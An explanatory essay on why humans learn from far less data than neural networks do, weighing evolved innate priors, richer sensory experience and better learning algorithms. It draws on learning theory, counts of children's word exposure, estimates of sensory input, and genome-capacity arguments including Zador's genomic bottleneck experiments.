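# Sample efficiency in humans and neural networks, and the role of evolved innate structure

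## Sample efficiency, priors and the two kinds of learning

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given task. The learner may be a child, a rat or a computer program. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers care about it because their most capable programs, artificial neural networks, learn from more data than any person could take in. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people need roughly 10 million to 100 million words to learn a language. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, get trillions.

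Researchers disagree about why people learn from less data than neural networks do. Some credit the innate structure that evolution gave the human brain. Others point to everything children see, hear and handle besides words. Others suspect that the brain is better at learning than any system engineers have built, or just much larger. The answer affects whether AI systems could learn from as little data as people do, and whether their builders would first have to repeat something like evolution.

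### What the measure leaves open

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The teenager also brings some sixteen years of seeing, moving and judging distances. Counted from birth, the figure is nearer 90,000 waking hours. Both figures are correct, and they differ only in what the learner could already do when the count began. A ratio between a person and a machine therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies that starting point for each. Patel allows for the teenager's earlier experience and still finds people far ahead of self-driving systems.

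Measuring sample efficiency also requires specifying a task and a target level of performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) imagines a program that stores every situation it has met with a good response, then handles each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, this program could master any video game for which someone can generate unlimited data, but its ability to generalise would remain as slight as it was at the start. Chollet concludes that we can infer little about a learner from its skill alone, since a developer can produce skill by supplying more data or writing it in by hand. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new situations differ from the old ones. Under this definition,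 "solving" a task means passing a threshold that someone must choose, and a higher threshold usually requires more data.

Samuel Knoche emphasizes starting states most, in his post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. He points out that the same network design can look very inefficient when it starts from nothing and very efficient when it starts from a good base. The explanation depends on how a network learns.

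### How a network learns

A neural network is a very large formula. Simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, pass numbers to one another along weighted links. Each weight is a parameter, an adjustable number often compared with a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The largest networks have trillions of parameters. Training usually starts from random values. A program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, works out which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced that error, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. The steps have to be small because a large correction for one example would undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, which is one reason training takes so many examples.

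For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into tokens (usually words or parts of words), and the correct output is the next token. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use almost any text they can get. Pretraining is this first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data closer to its intended use.

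Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score (the reward), and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A score carries much less information than a worked answer. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe reinforcement learning as notoriously sample-inefficient even on simple tasks. Patel notes that a language model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice.

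A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn a task from examples or instructions in its input. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given the documentation for a programming tool that was not in its training data can often use the tool correctly straight away. Because its parameters have not changed, it loses this skill when the documentation is no longer in the input.

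*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows how much the route matters by comparing ways of learning on 749 software-repair tasks. Reinforcement learning needed the largest budget, about 505 attempts per task, to reach its best result of 17.7 per cent of tasks solved at a single try. It still solved fewer tasks than a method that first put the record of earlier attempts into the model's input and then trained the improved behaviour into the parameters.

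### What a prior is worth

A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees the data in question. Every learner needs one. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, someone learns that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One person, thinking of the number line, guesses "3,4 -> 5". Another guesses "3,4 -> 3" because it looks more like the original. Both guesses fit the data equally well, so a learner can only choose between them by using a prior.

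Some priors come from earlier learning, such as the teenager's sense of distance or the priors a network gets from pretraining. Innate structure is the part of an organism's priors that comes from its genes and development rather than its experience. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) attributes the whole difference in word intake between a child and a model to the prior knowledge each brings to the data. This strong claim raises the question of how much data a prior can save.

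Learning theory has an exact answer for one simple case. Suppose that the truth is one of a finite list of hypotheses, and write |H| for the length of the list. The learner gets m examples, which come at random from the same source as the cases it will face later, and adopts any hypothesis that fits them all. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of lecture slides, proves the standard result, which amounts to saying that

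m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples suffice. Here ε is the share of future cases on which the learner may still be wrong, and δ is the chance of doing worse than that through an unlucky draw of examples.

In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The list holds at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

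With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 337 examples for 2^20 hypotheses (about a million) and 199 for 2^10 (about a thousand). Picking one item out of 2^20 takes twenty bits, or yes-or-no answers, and picking one out of 2^10 takes ten. So ten bits of correct prior save about 140 examples, or 14 per bit. If the learner may be wrong on only 1 case in 100, instead of 5, each bit saves about 69.

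The prior ruled out 99.9% of the hypotheses but reduced the data requirement by only about two-fifths. To reduce it a thousandfold when the list of hypotheses is long, a prior has to supply roughly 999 of every 1,000 bits that the learner would otherwise have to learn from data.

A prior that strong can still be very short to state. Suppose that each case has 20 yes-or-no features and that the learner allows any rule for sorting cases into two groups. There are 2^(2^20) such rules, and naming one takes about a million bits. The formula then gives about 14.5 million examples, although only about a million distinct cases exist. Mohri notes in his slides that learning without any restriction does require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of features. If the learner instead assumes that the rule has the form "these features present, those absent, the rest irrelevant", only 3^20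 rules remain, and about 500 examples are enough. This one-line assumption removes nearly all of the million bits. The length of a prior and the amount of data it saves are different quantities, which matters for the later discussion of what a genome can hold.

The formula gives a loose guarantee. Even when only one hypothesis is left on the list and there is nothing more to learn, it still gives 60 examples. Mohri warns that it is loose for large lists and uninformative for infinite ones, so it should not be used to estimate how many tokens a language model needs.

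All of this assumes that the correct hypothesis is on the list. If the prior excludes it, no amount of data can recover it, and the learner can at best find the wrong hypothesis with the lowest error rate. Even that takes more examples, because the learner can no longer discard a hypothesis at its first mistake and has to compare error rates. In Mohri's bound for this case, the factor 1/ε becomes 1/(2ε²). For 2^10 hypotheses, the learner needs about 2,120 examples, compared with 199 before, to be confident that every measured error rate is within five percentage points of the true one.

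A less serious mistake is to give the correct hypothesis a low probability without excluding it. When a learner spreads its initial confidence unevenly, ln(1/p) replaces ln|H| in the first formula, where p is the initial probability it gives the correct hypothesis. If an even spread over the list would set p at 2^−20, a learner that sets it at 2^−30 needs about 140 extra examples. Raising p from 2^−20 to 2^−10 would reduce the number needed by the same amount.

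People, too, do worse when a task doesn't fit their priors. Given a few points on a flat surface, they can quickly find by eye a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. Chollet cites experiments in which people had to find the longest route instead, and they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. He takes this as a sign that human intelligence relies on machinery that evolved for navigation.

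### Evolution and lifetime learning

People could have got their priors from evolution, lifetime learning or both. Evolution changes a population's genes over generations because animals with some genes leave more offspring than animals with others. Lifetime learning changes one individual's brain through experience, and those changes are lost when the individual dies, except for whatever others have learned from it. Chollet describes evolution as a channel of extremely low bandwidth, which can record only features of the world that affect survival and reproduction and stay stable for long enough. Evolution could therefore equip a child to expect objects to be solid, but it could hardly supply the vocabulary of Portuguese.

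Evolution is a slow process that tunes a faster one, learning within a lifetime. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, compares this with meta-learning, which trains a learner on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In one well-known algorithm, an inner loop starts from parameters θ and takes a single learning step on task t, which gives new parameters φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ), where L_t is the error on that task and α is the step size. An outer loop then adjusts θ to minimize the errors after the step, L_t(φ_t), over all the tasks. The resulting θ is a good starting point for learning, though it may not perform well on any of the tasks before the step. Evolution corresponds to the outer loop and learning within a lifetime to the inner one. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, cites a simulation by Hinton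 and Nowlan as a demonstration that evolution can select for faster learning.

Pretraining resembles both lifetime learning and evolution. It adjusts the parameters of one network, as lifetime learning adjusts one brain, but it also provides the starting point for all later learning. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, regards it as a crude substitute for evolution. Patel rejects the comparison, arguing that a genome is far too small to hold a trained network's parameters.

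### Three explanations and what they predict

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is the best-known advocate of evolved priors. He argues that most animal behaviour depends on genetically specified wiring and comparatively little on clever learning. If that is true of people, newborns should show abilities that they could not have learned from experience. Adults should be much slower at tasks when familiar cues are removed, though this would also happen if they had learned to use those cues. An ordinary learning algorithm should also learn quickly when given the right priors.

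Knoche gives evolution some of the credit but emphasizes richer lifetime experience more than Zador does. He writes that a teenager learning to drive is fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining, and that a child hears words amid sights, sounds and touches that show what the words are about. On this view, the gap between humans and networks should shrink when data from all the senses is counted, and a network that received everything a child senses should come close to matching the child. People who receive much less sensory data should also learn more slowly in general, but Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both object that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. According to the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, on Gwern Branwen's website, they often do much worse on language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason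 about unfamiliar problems, often stays normal. This seems a good argument against explaining the gap by the volume of sensory data. It is a weaker argument against explaining it by the quality of the data, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets answers to questions.

The remaining possibility is that the brain is a better or bigger learner. If its advantage comes from size, existing networks should need less and less data as they grow, without any new ideas. If it comes from a better method, the advantage should persist when a machine of any affordable size gets the same experience. Byrnes thinks the brain has a better method, and in a comment on Knoche's post he proposes a test in which any known general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He is confident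 that no such algorithm would end up driving like a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way. Knoche agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing but doubts that they will prove exotic. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. Both predictions are informed guesses, since nobody has run either experiment.

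The explanations overlap, because if the brain does have a better learning method, evolution produced it, and so in a sense it is an evolved prior too. Chollet separates knowledge priors, such as the expectation that objects persist, from priors about how to learn. He argues that a fair test of intelligence should allow for knowledge priors, while priors about how to learn are the intelligence being tested. He admits that the line is not sharp, but the distinction suggests which skills to examine. An inherited expectation about objects or faces should help little with algebra or computer programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, whereas an inherited gift for learning should help with both. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, bases his case for a better learner on skills of this kind.

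## How much data people and models receive

Researchers estimate how many words a person hears from birth to adulthood by recording sample days and multiplying. The estimate depends on which families they recorded and what they counted as input.

### Counting a child's words

The most widely used counts of the words children hear come from small recorders that children wear in a pocket. Between 2006 and 2009, 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area recorded one day a month, most of them for about six months. This produced 3,213 usable twelve-hour recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months. Software separated adult speech from the child's own voice, other children, television and background noise, then estimated the number of adult words from the pattern of consonants and vowels. For 70 hours that people also transcribed, the software's estimates averaged 2 per cent below the human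 counts. The children heard about 12,300 adult words in twelve hours, and this number hardly changed with age after the first few months.

At that rate a child hears about 4.5 million words a year and 58 million by the age of 13. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on no more text than a child receives, start from the same recordings. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a range of 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 24 million to 84 million by age 12, and rounds this up to 100 million. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) uses the rounded figure, 100 million words by age 13, as an upper limit. This limit is generous for speech, but it extrapolates a rate from the first four years of life to the school years, when children also start to read.

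Older figures came from much smaller samples. In the best-known study, Hart and Risley (1995) had observers visit 42 families for an hour a month and extrapolated from those visits. They concluded that by age four the children of professional parents had heard 30 million more words than children in families on public assistance. In the Denver recordings, the gap between children of the most and least educated mothers was about 4 million words. A gap of 30 million appeared only between the most and least talkative 2 per cent of families. Hart and Risley's observers tended to visit in the early evening, when families talk a lot, and some parents may have talked more because an observer was there.

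Differences between individual families are still large. In one set of 321 recordings of two- to four-year-olds, the daily count of adult words ranged from 3,177 to 45,478. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* found average counts of 972 to 2,729 words an hour across published home studies. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) uses a range of 600 to 3,000 words an hour and shows how much the lifetime total depends on the assumed hourly rate and daily hours. At 1,800 words an hour and 12 attentive hours a day, a person hears 142 million words in 18 years, compared with 32 million at 600 words an hour and 8 hours a day.

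Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person receives about 200 million tokens by adulthood, based on 2,000 words an hour, heard or seen. This assumes roughly 16 hours a day for 18 years and counts each word as one token. The total is high for speech alone but not for someone who reads. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts speech at between 100,000 and about a million words a month. Two or three books a week add some 10 million words a year, so a bookish 20-year-old who hears speech at the upper bound may have taken in 400 million words. Frank points out that a child at the lower bound can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Among children in Denver, the number of adult words around a child explained at most 8 per cent of the variation in scores on language and cognitive tests.

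The range widens again outside North America, mostly depending on whether overheard speech counts. Mothers among the Tseltal, a Mayan people in southern Mexico, carry their infants on their backs and seldom speak to them. According to *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, other people address a Tseltal child under three for less than four minutes an hour, but the child overhears another 21 minutes of talk. Schick and Stoll (2025), in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, found similar amounts among the Shipibo-Konibo of the Peruvian Amazon, with 3.9 minutes an hour of speech to the child and 16.3 minutes of speech around it. Dupoux, in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), assumes 400 milliseconds per word when converting between hours and words. At that rate, a Shipibo-Konibo child hears about 600 words an hour of directed speech,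 or about 3,000 including overheard speech.

Schick and Stoll warn that such comparisons are very sensitive to method, so the figure of 3,000 does not show that these children hear more than children in Denver. It does show that the choice of what to count can make a fivefold difference. Their own results do not settle which speech to count. How often a word was addressed to a child best predicted how often the child used it, but from the age of two, overheard speech also predicted it. Speech from other children, which the Denver software did not count, was a better predictor than speech from adults.

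### From words to a ratio

Developers count training text in tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen 3, trained on 36 trillion, and Meta released Llama 4 Scout, trained on about 40 trillion. Many companies keep their figures secret, but Patel estimates that frontier models (the most capable ones) are trained on between tens and hundreds of trillions.

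Take Qwen 3. An English word comes to about one and a third tokens, so 36 trillion tokens make roughly 27 trillion words. The conversion is rough, since the text also includes other languages and computer code. Dividing 27 trillion by the 100 million words of the BabyLM limit gives 270,000. Other choices of person give quite different ratios:

| Person | Words received | Words in Qwen 3's training text per word received |
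|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old at Frank's lower bound | 6 million | 4,500,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old at the average Denver rate | 58 million | 470,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old at the BabyLM limit | 100 million | 270,000 |
| Adult, by Patel's estimate | 200 million | 135,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads heavily, by Frank's estimate | 400 million | 68,000 |

Patel's figure of "close to a million fold" therefore holds only if the amount of training text is near the top of his range. But the ratio for an adult is at least tens of thousands under any reasonable assumptions.

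These ratios go out of date quickly. In 2023 Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), for models trained on about a trillion tokens. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 4.5 million words a year, that is some 400 billion words, about the size of the text behind GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. At the same pace, Qwen 3's text would take six million years. The ratio has grown because developers have used more text, and some of that growth reflects what they could afford rather than what a network needs.

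A more basic problem is that the ratio does not measure sample efficiency, which has to be compared on the same task and at the same level of performance. A model trained on 27 trillion words can write programs and answer questions about tax law in several languages, which no thirteen-year-old can do. But the thirteen-year-old needed far fewer words to learn to hold a conversation.

Word learning allows a closer comparison, because researchers can score children and models on much the same thing. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses parents' repeated reports of which words their children said, covering 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In its model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If each hearing of a word counted as much as the last, κ would be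 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can learn "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo.

Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of κ clustered around 1. Unlike these networks, children seem to learn more from each new sentence as they grow.

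That finding fits more than one explanation of the gap. Children's memory and speed of processing improve over the first three years, and much of that may be growth under genetic control. They also use words they know to work out new ones, which is lifetime learning. Frank doubts that the order of the input is responsible, since parents don't usually tune their speech to the child's level and sorting text from easy to hard hasn't helped language models. His evidence for the acceleration is a statistical fit to parents' reports. Some of the acceleration must come from children getting better at speaking rather than at learning words, but probably not all of it.

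### Counting the senses

A child receives much more than words. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known attempt to count the rest in lecture slides from 2024. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a child spends awake in four years:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

That is 1.15 petabytes, which he compared with 20 terabytes of training text (10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each). By this count, people need more data than the model, since a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much and a twelve-year-old, on the same assumptions, about 170 times as much.

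The weakest number is the 10 bytes a second. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured how much information the output cells of guinea-pig retinas carry when the animal's eye receives natural-looking scenes. They estimated that a human retina, with about a million such cells, sends some 10 million bits a second. This works out at 10 *bits* per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. His total also counts both eyes in full, although they see nearly the same scene. Suppose that the second eye adds only a fifth to what the first one sends, and that a child is awake for 200 million seconds by age 12. Then

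1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits,

or 300 terabytes. The text needs updating as well. Forty trillion tokens at 2 bytes each take up 80 terabytes, so the child's lead shrinks from 170 to about 4.

The gap grows again if one counts information rather than storage. English is predictable enough that a token of about four letters carries perhaps 4 bits of information, though a computer uses 16 to store it. The text then comes to 1.6 × 10^14 bits, and the twelve-year-old's visual input is about 15 times as large. But this comparison overstates the child's relative input, because it removes the predictable part of the text while counting the whole visual signal as it leaves the eye. Much of that signal may be repetitive, as when a child in a cot looks at the same ceiling for ten minutes. Nobody has a good figure for how much visual information remains once repetition over minutes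 and days is removed.

Patel counts in tokens instead and gets the opposite result. He estimates a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, well below what frontier models read. Spread over the waking hours of 18 years, this is between a few dozen and about a thousand tokens a second. To match 40 trillion tokens of text by age 12, a child would have to take in 200,000 a second. A child therefore receives either far more or far less data than a model, depending on how many tokens a second of sight counts as, and there is no natural way to set that number.

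The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, expresses only about 10. Over the same 200 million seconds, the sensory rate gives 1,250 times the information in the 40-trillion-token text, and the behavioural rate gives one eighty-thousandth of it. The brain discards nearly everything it senses. It may still need that much input to select from, but the rate of input is a poor measure of how much a child learns from it.

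### People who lack a sense

The objection from Patel and Byrnes about blind and deaf people holds only if those people receive far less data. Byrnes thinks, without having checked the figure, that sight provides more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and sight and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. The estimate above gave a child 15 times as much information as the text corpus. If Byrnes is right, a child born blind would receive at most about a seventh as much as the corpus.

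The argument depends on the 99 per cent figure, which rests on the same disputed counting. If hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are together supply as much information as sight, a blind child keeps half of the total and still receives more than the model. Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites studies for the claim that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, though few people who know blind adults would dispute it. If the loss of data really is a hundredfold, its effect would have to be much more conspicuous than a few points on a test.

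Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still become fully general intelligences. He gives no count of signed input, and a deaf child with signing parents may see about as much language as a hearing child hears. These children learn to sign at roughly the same ages as hearing children learn to speak. Most deaf children, though, have hearing parents, and if nobody around them signs, they can spend years with very little language of any kind. Children who first encounter a full language late in childhood tend to have lasting trouble with its grammar.

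For deaf people, at least, some of the low scores on language tasks that the essay on Gwern Branwen's website describes may come from missing language rather than missing sensation. Late signers' lasting trouble with grammar also suggests that the timing of the data matters, not only the total, since extra years of signing often don't make up for a late start. This is easier to explain if the brain has a period in early life when it is ready for language, which would be part of its innate structure.

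People who are both deaf and blind would provide the hardest test of how much a person can learn from limited sensory data. Helen Keller, the famous case, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so her life can't show what someone would become without either sense from birth. It does show how much a person can achieve through touch with an exceptional teacher. She began to learn words, spelled into her hand, when she was six, and went on to earn a university degree and write books.

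Besides handling objects and getting answers to questions, a blind child chooses much of its own data and finds out at once what follows from each action. A model learning from a text corpus, however large, does not act and observe the results. Frank lists this interactive side of childhood among his candidate explanations, separately from the amount of sensation. In the Denver recordings, adults spoke about as many words near two-year-olds as near six-month-olds, but the daily number of back-and-forth exchanges rose from about 240 at six months to about 550 at two years.

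The comparison also has to include the images and video that models are now trained on. Byrnes makes this point against counts that compare a sighted child's data with a model's text alone. Developers seldom publish how much of this material they use, so outsiders can't calculate the total. In small-scale training, adding images has not helped much so far. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that none of the contest's entries trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. There were few such entries, though, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for objects that a child can pick up.

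## What the genome can store

A count of the data a child receives leaves out any structure already in the child's brain. Evolution can supply that structure only through the genome, apart from some help from the contents of the egg and conditions in the womb, so the size of the genome limits how much a person can inherit. Hardly anyone disputes the calculation of this limit, but people draw opposite conclusions from it.

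### Base pairs and synapses

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four kinds, so it carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome carries at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this with the contents of a compact disc. Patel gives a figure of 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, apparently by counting a whole byte per letter. Everyone inherits a copy of the genome from each parent, but the two copies differ at only about one letter in a thousand, so the second adds little information.

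Much of this 750-megabyte sequence seems to do nothing useful. Only 1 to 2 per cent of it codes for proteins. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of it, including many of the sequences that control when and where genes are active. That leaves perhaps 75 megabytes for building the whole body, including the brain.

Zador, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), works out how long a complete wiring list would be. He assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^3 synapses each, which makes 10^14 (100 trillion) synapses. Picking out one target among 10^11 neurons takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the list would need

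10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

Specifying the brain's connections would take some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, without counting the strength of each connection. Even a lenient estimate of one bit per synapse comes to 10^14 bits, about 17,000 times what the genome can store.

A genome can list every connection in a small enough brain. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 entries of one bit each, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome has 100 million base pairs, enough to hold about 2,000 copies of that table. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome can't list every connection in a human brain.

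Storage size is weaker evidence than it seems for Patel's argument that a genome can't hold a trained network. Frontier models fill terabytes, but a language model with a billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 megabytes, and models of that size can hold a simple conversation. The genome has room for a network of that size. A better objection is that genes code for proteins and for when and where cells make them, and nobody knows of a mechanism that could read DNA as a list of synaptic strengths.

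### Short rules for large circuits

The limit rules out wiring without a pattern, but a short description can specify any number of connections if they follow a regular pattern. Zador's simplest example is the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid of any size.

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for much of the 2010s, connect each unit to only a small patch of the image and give every unit the same set of weights. Suppose an image has 28 × 28 pixels and the next layer has as many units. If every unit connected to every pixel, the layer would have 784 × 784 = 614,656 adjustable weights. With patches of 5 × 5 pixels and shared weights, it has only 25. That is a nearly 25,000-fold reduction, larger than the 17,000-fold gap between the genome and a brain with one bit per synapse. The network also needs fewer examples, because whatever it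 learns about edges in one corner applies everywhere else. Engineers took the idea partly from the visual cortex. A brain can't keep thousands of synapses exactly equal, but the same genes are at work in every patch of tissue.

Zador also gives a quite different kind of rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. This rule fits in one sentence and specifies a very strong player, but the network still has to be found. A genome could likewise specify a way of learning and leave the rest to experience.

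So a small genome can still encode a strong prior, just as a one-line assumption removed nearly a million bits of uncertainty in the earlier example of sorting rules, but it can't store facts one by one. By the estimate in the previous section, a training text of 40 trillion tokens carries about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, about 27,000 times the genome's capacity. If evolution is the reason people can learn without such a text, it must have given them something much more general than the text's contents.

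### Zador's case for innate wiring

Zador calls the limit on inherited wiring the genomic bottleneck, but argues that the genome still passes on a great deal of structure. He starts with how many labelled examples networks need. One collection of questions and answers about pictures had more than 10 million entries. A child would have to ask a question every waking second for most of a year to gather as many. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, infer that children learn mostly from unlabelled experience, which is far more plentiful. Zador accepts that evolution may have produced a powerful algorithm for this, but he doubts that it is the main explanation, because a colt that walks within hours of birth has had little time to use it.

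He also argues from natural selection. Suppose one species reaches 98 per cent of its adult performance at birth, while a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Natural selection favours learning only if it makes the adults more capable, which is likely when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal, for example, can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

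Zador expects a mixture of innate structure and learning in most cases. Rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is at a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the pup has to learn each map. Zador calls the inherited part a scaffold and suggests that language areas in the human brain work similarly.

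The argument is most convincing for animals that grow up quickly, and Zador describes humans as an outlier. He also points out that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago and that their brains show no sign of using principles that a mouse's brain lacks. If that is right, evolution had little time to add anything elaborate for language or reasoning, so any innate advantage people have in those areas would have to be fairly simple or much older than the human species.

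Zador thinks the bottleneck may even be useful, since a genome with no room for specific solutions has to rely on general ones. In support, he notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as the human one, so the human genome could have been larger. This seems to be weak evidence, because much of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences. The rate at which selection can remove harmful mutations probably limits the useful content of a genome more than its length does.

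### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small genome could produce a network that works before any training. Their artificial genome is a small neural network. Each unit in the main network has a binary label that represents the mix of molecules on a neuron's surface. The genome network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair generates the whole main network.

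Training alternates between the two networks. The main network learns from some examples, and the genome network then learns to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as its size allows. The genome network generates a new main network with these approximate strengths, and the next round begins.

For recognizing handwritten digits, the main network had 636,010 parameters and the genome had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. After 500 rounds, the genome generated a network that got 94 per cent of new digits right with no further training. An ordinary network reached 98 per cent after full training, and a random one gets 10 per cent. With a genome of only 613 parameters, accuracy before training was 79 per cent. A simple linear classifier for these digits has 7,850 parameters and gets about 92 per cent right.

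Networks for harder tasks generally compressed less well. A network for sorting small colour photographs into ten categories reached 76 per cent accuracy before training at 92-fold compression, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network. A network for the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues concentrated on only 4.9-fold compression for a simulated running animal.

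The generated networks started out ahead but didn't learn any faster. On the photographs, they followed the same learning curve as a random network, starting from a later point on it. Such a head start saves a fixed amount of data on the task that shaped the genome, but it can slow learning on other tasks. A network generated for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a random network did, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

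A genome fitted to the photographs transferred better, cutting the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Directly copying all the trained network's weights worked equally well but required 92 times as many numbers. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the earliest layer, the compressed version did better than the direct copy, reaching 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. These results support Zador's idea that compression keeps what is general, at least for the early stages of vision.

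The results for the running animal support the same conclusion. Without compression, it often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the experimenters made gravity 50 per cent stronger.

None of these ratios reaches 17,000, let alone 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest workable genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger brains should allow higher ratios. But the logarithm comes from the length of the labels, so it doesn't show that the wiring for a difficult skill would compress as well as the wiring for reading digits.

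Their method also writes what a network has learned back into its genome, which animals can't do. The experiment shows that a small genome can hold a working circuit, but not that random mutation and selection would find it. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023), which studies the bottleneck using the wiring rules of development, says that nobody has yet matched evolution's ability to discover powerful designs.

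### What could be inherited

Besides a finished circuit, a genome could pass on compact aids to learning, such as wiring rules and learning rules. Neurons of different types carry different molecules on their surfaces, and growing fibres use these to find their partners, so one wiring rule can cover millions of cells. A learning rule can be even shorter. For example, a rule that strengthens a synapse when the neuron before it helps to fire the neuron after it needs only some molecular machinery, which every synapse of that type can share.

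In a December 2025 interview with Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone emphasized loss functions, the formulas for the error that training is meant to reduce. Language models mostly use a simple one, but Marblestone suggested that evolution may have built many for different areas of the brain and turned them on at different stages of development. Together these would form a curriculum based on what helped earlier animals survive.

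A loss function can reduce the data a learner needs by determining what it tries to learn. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, point out that there are 2^10,000 ways to divide 10,000 pictures of faces into two groups, and hardly any of them matter. A network can learn a useless distinction, such as eyelash length, as easily as a useful one, such as identity or age, so something has to steer it towards the useful ones.

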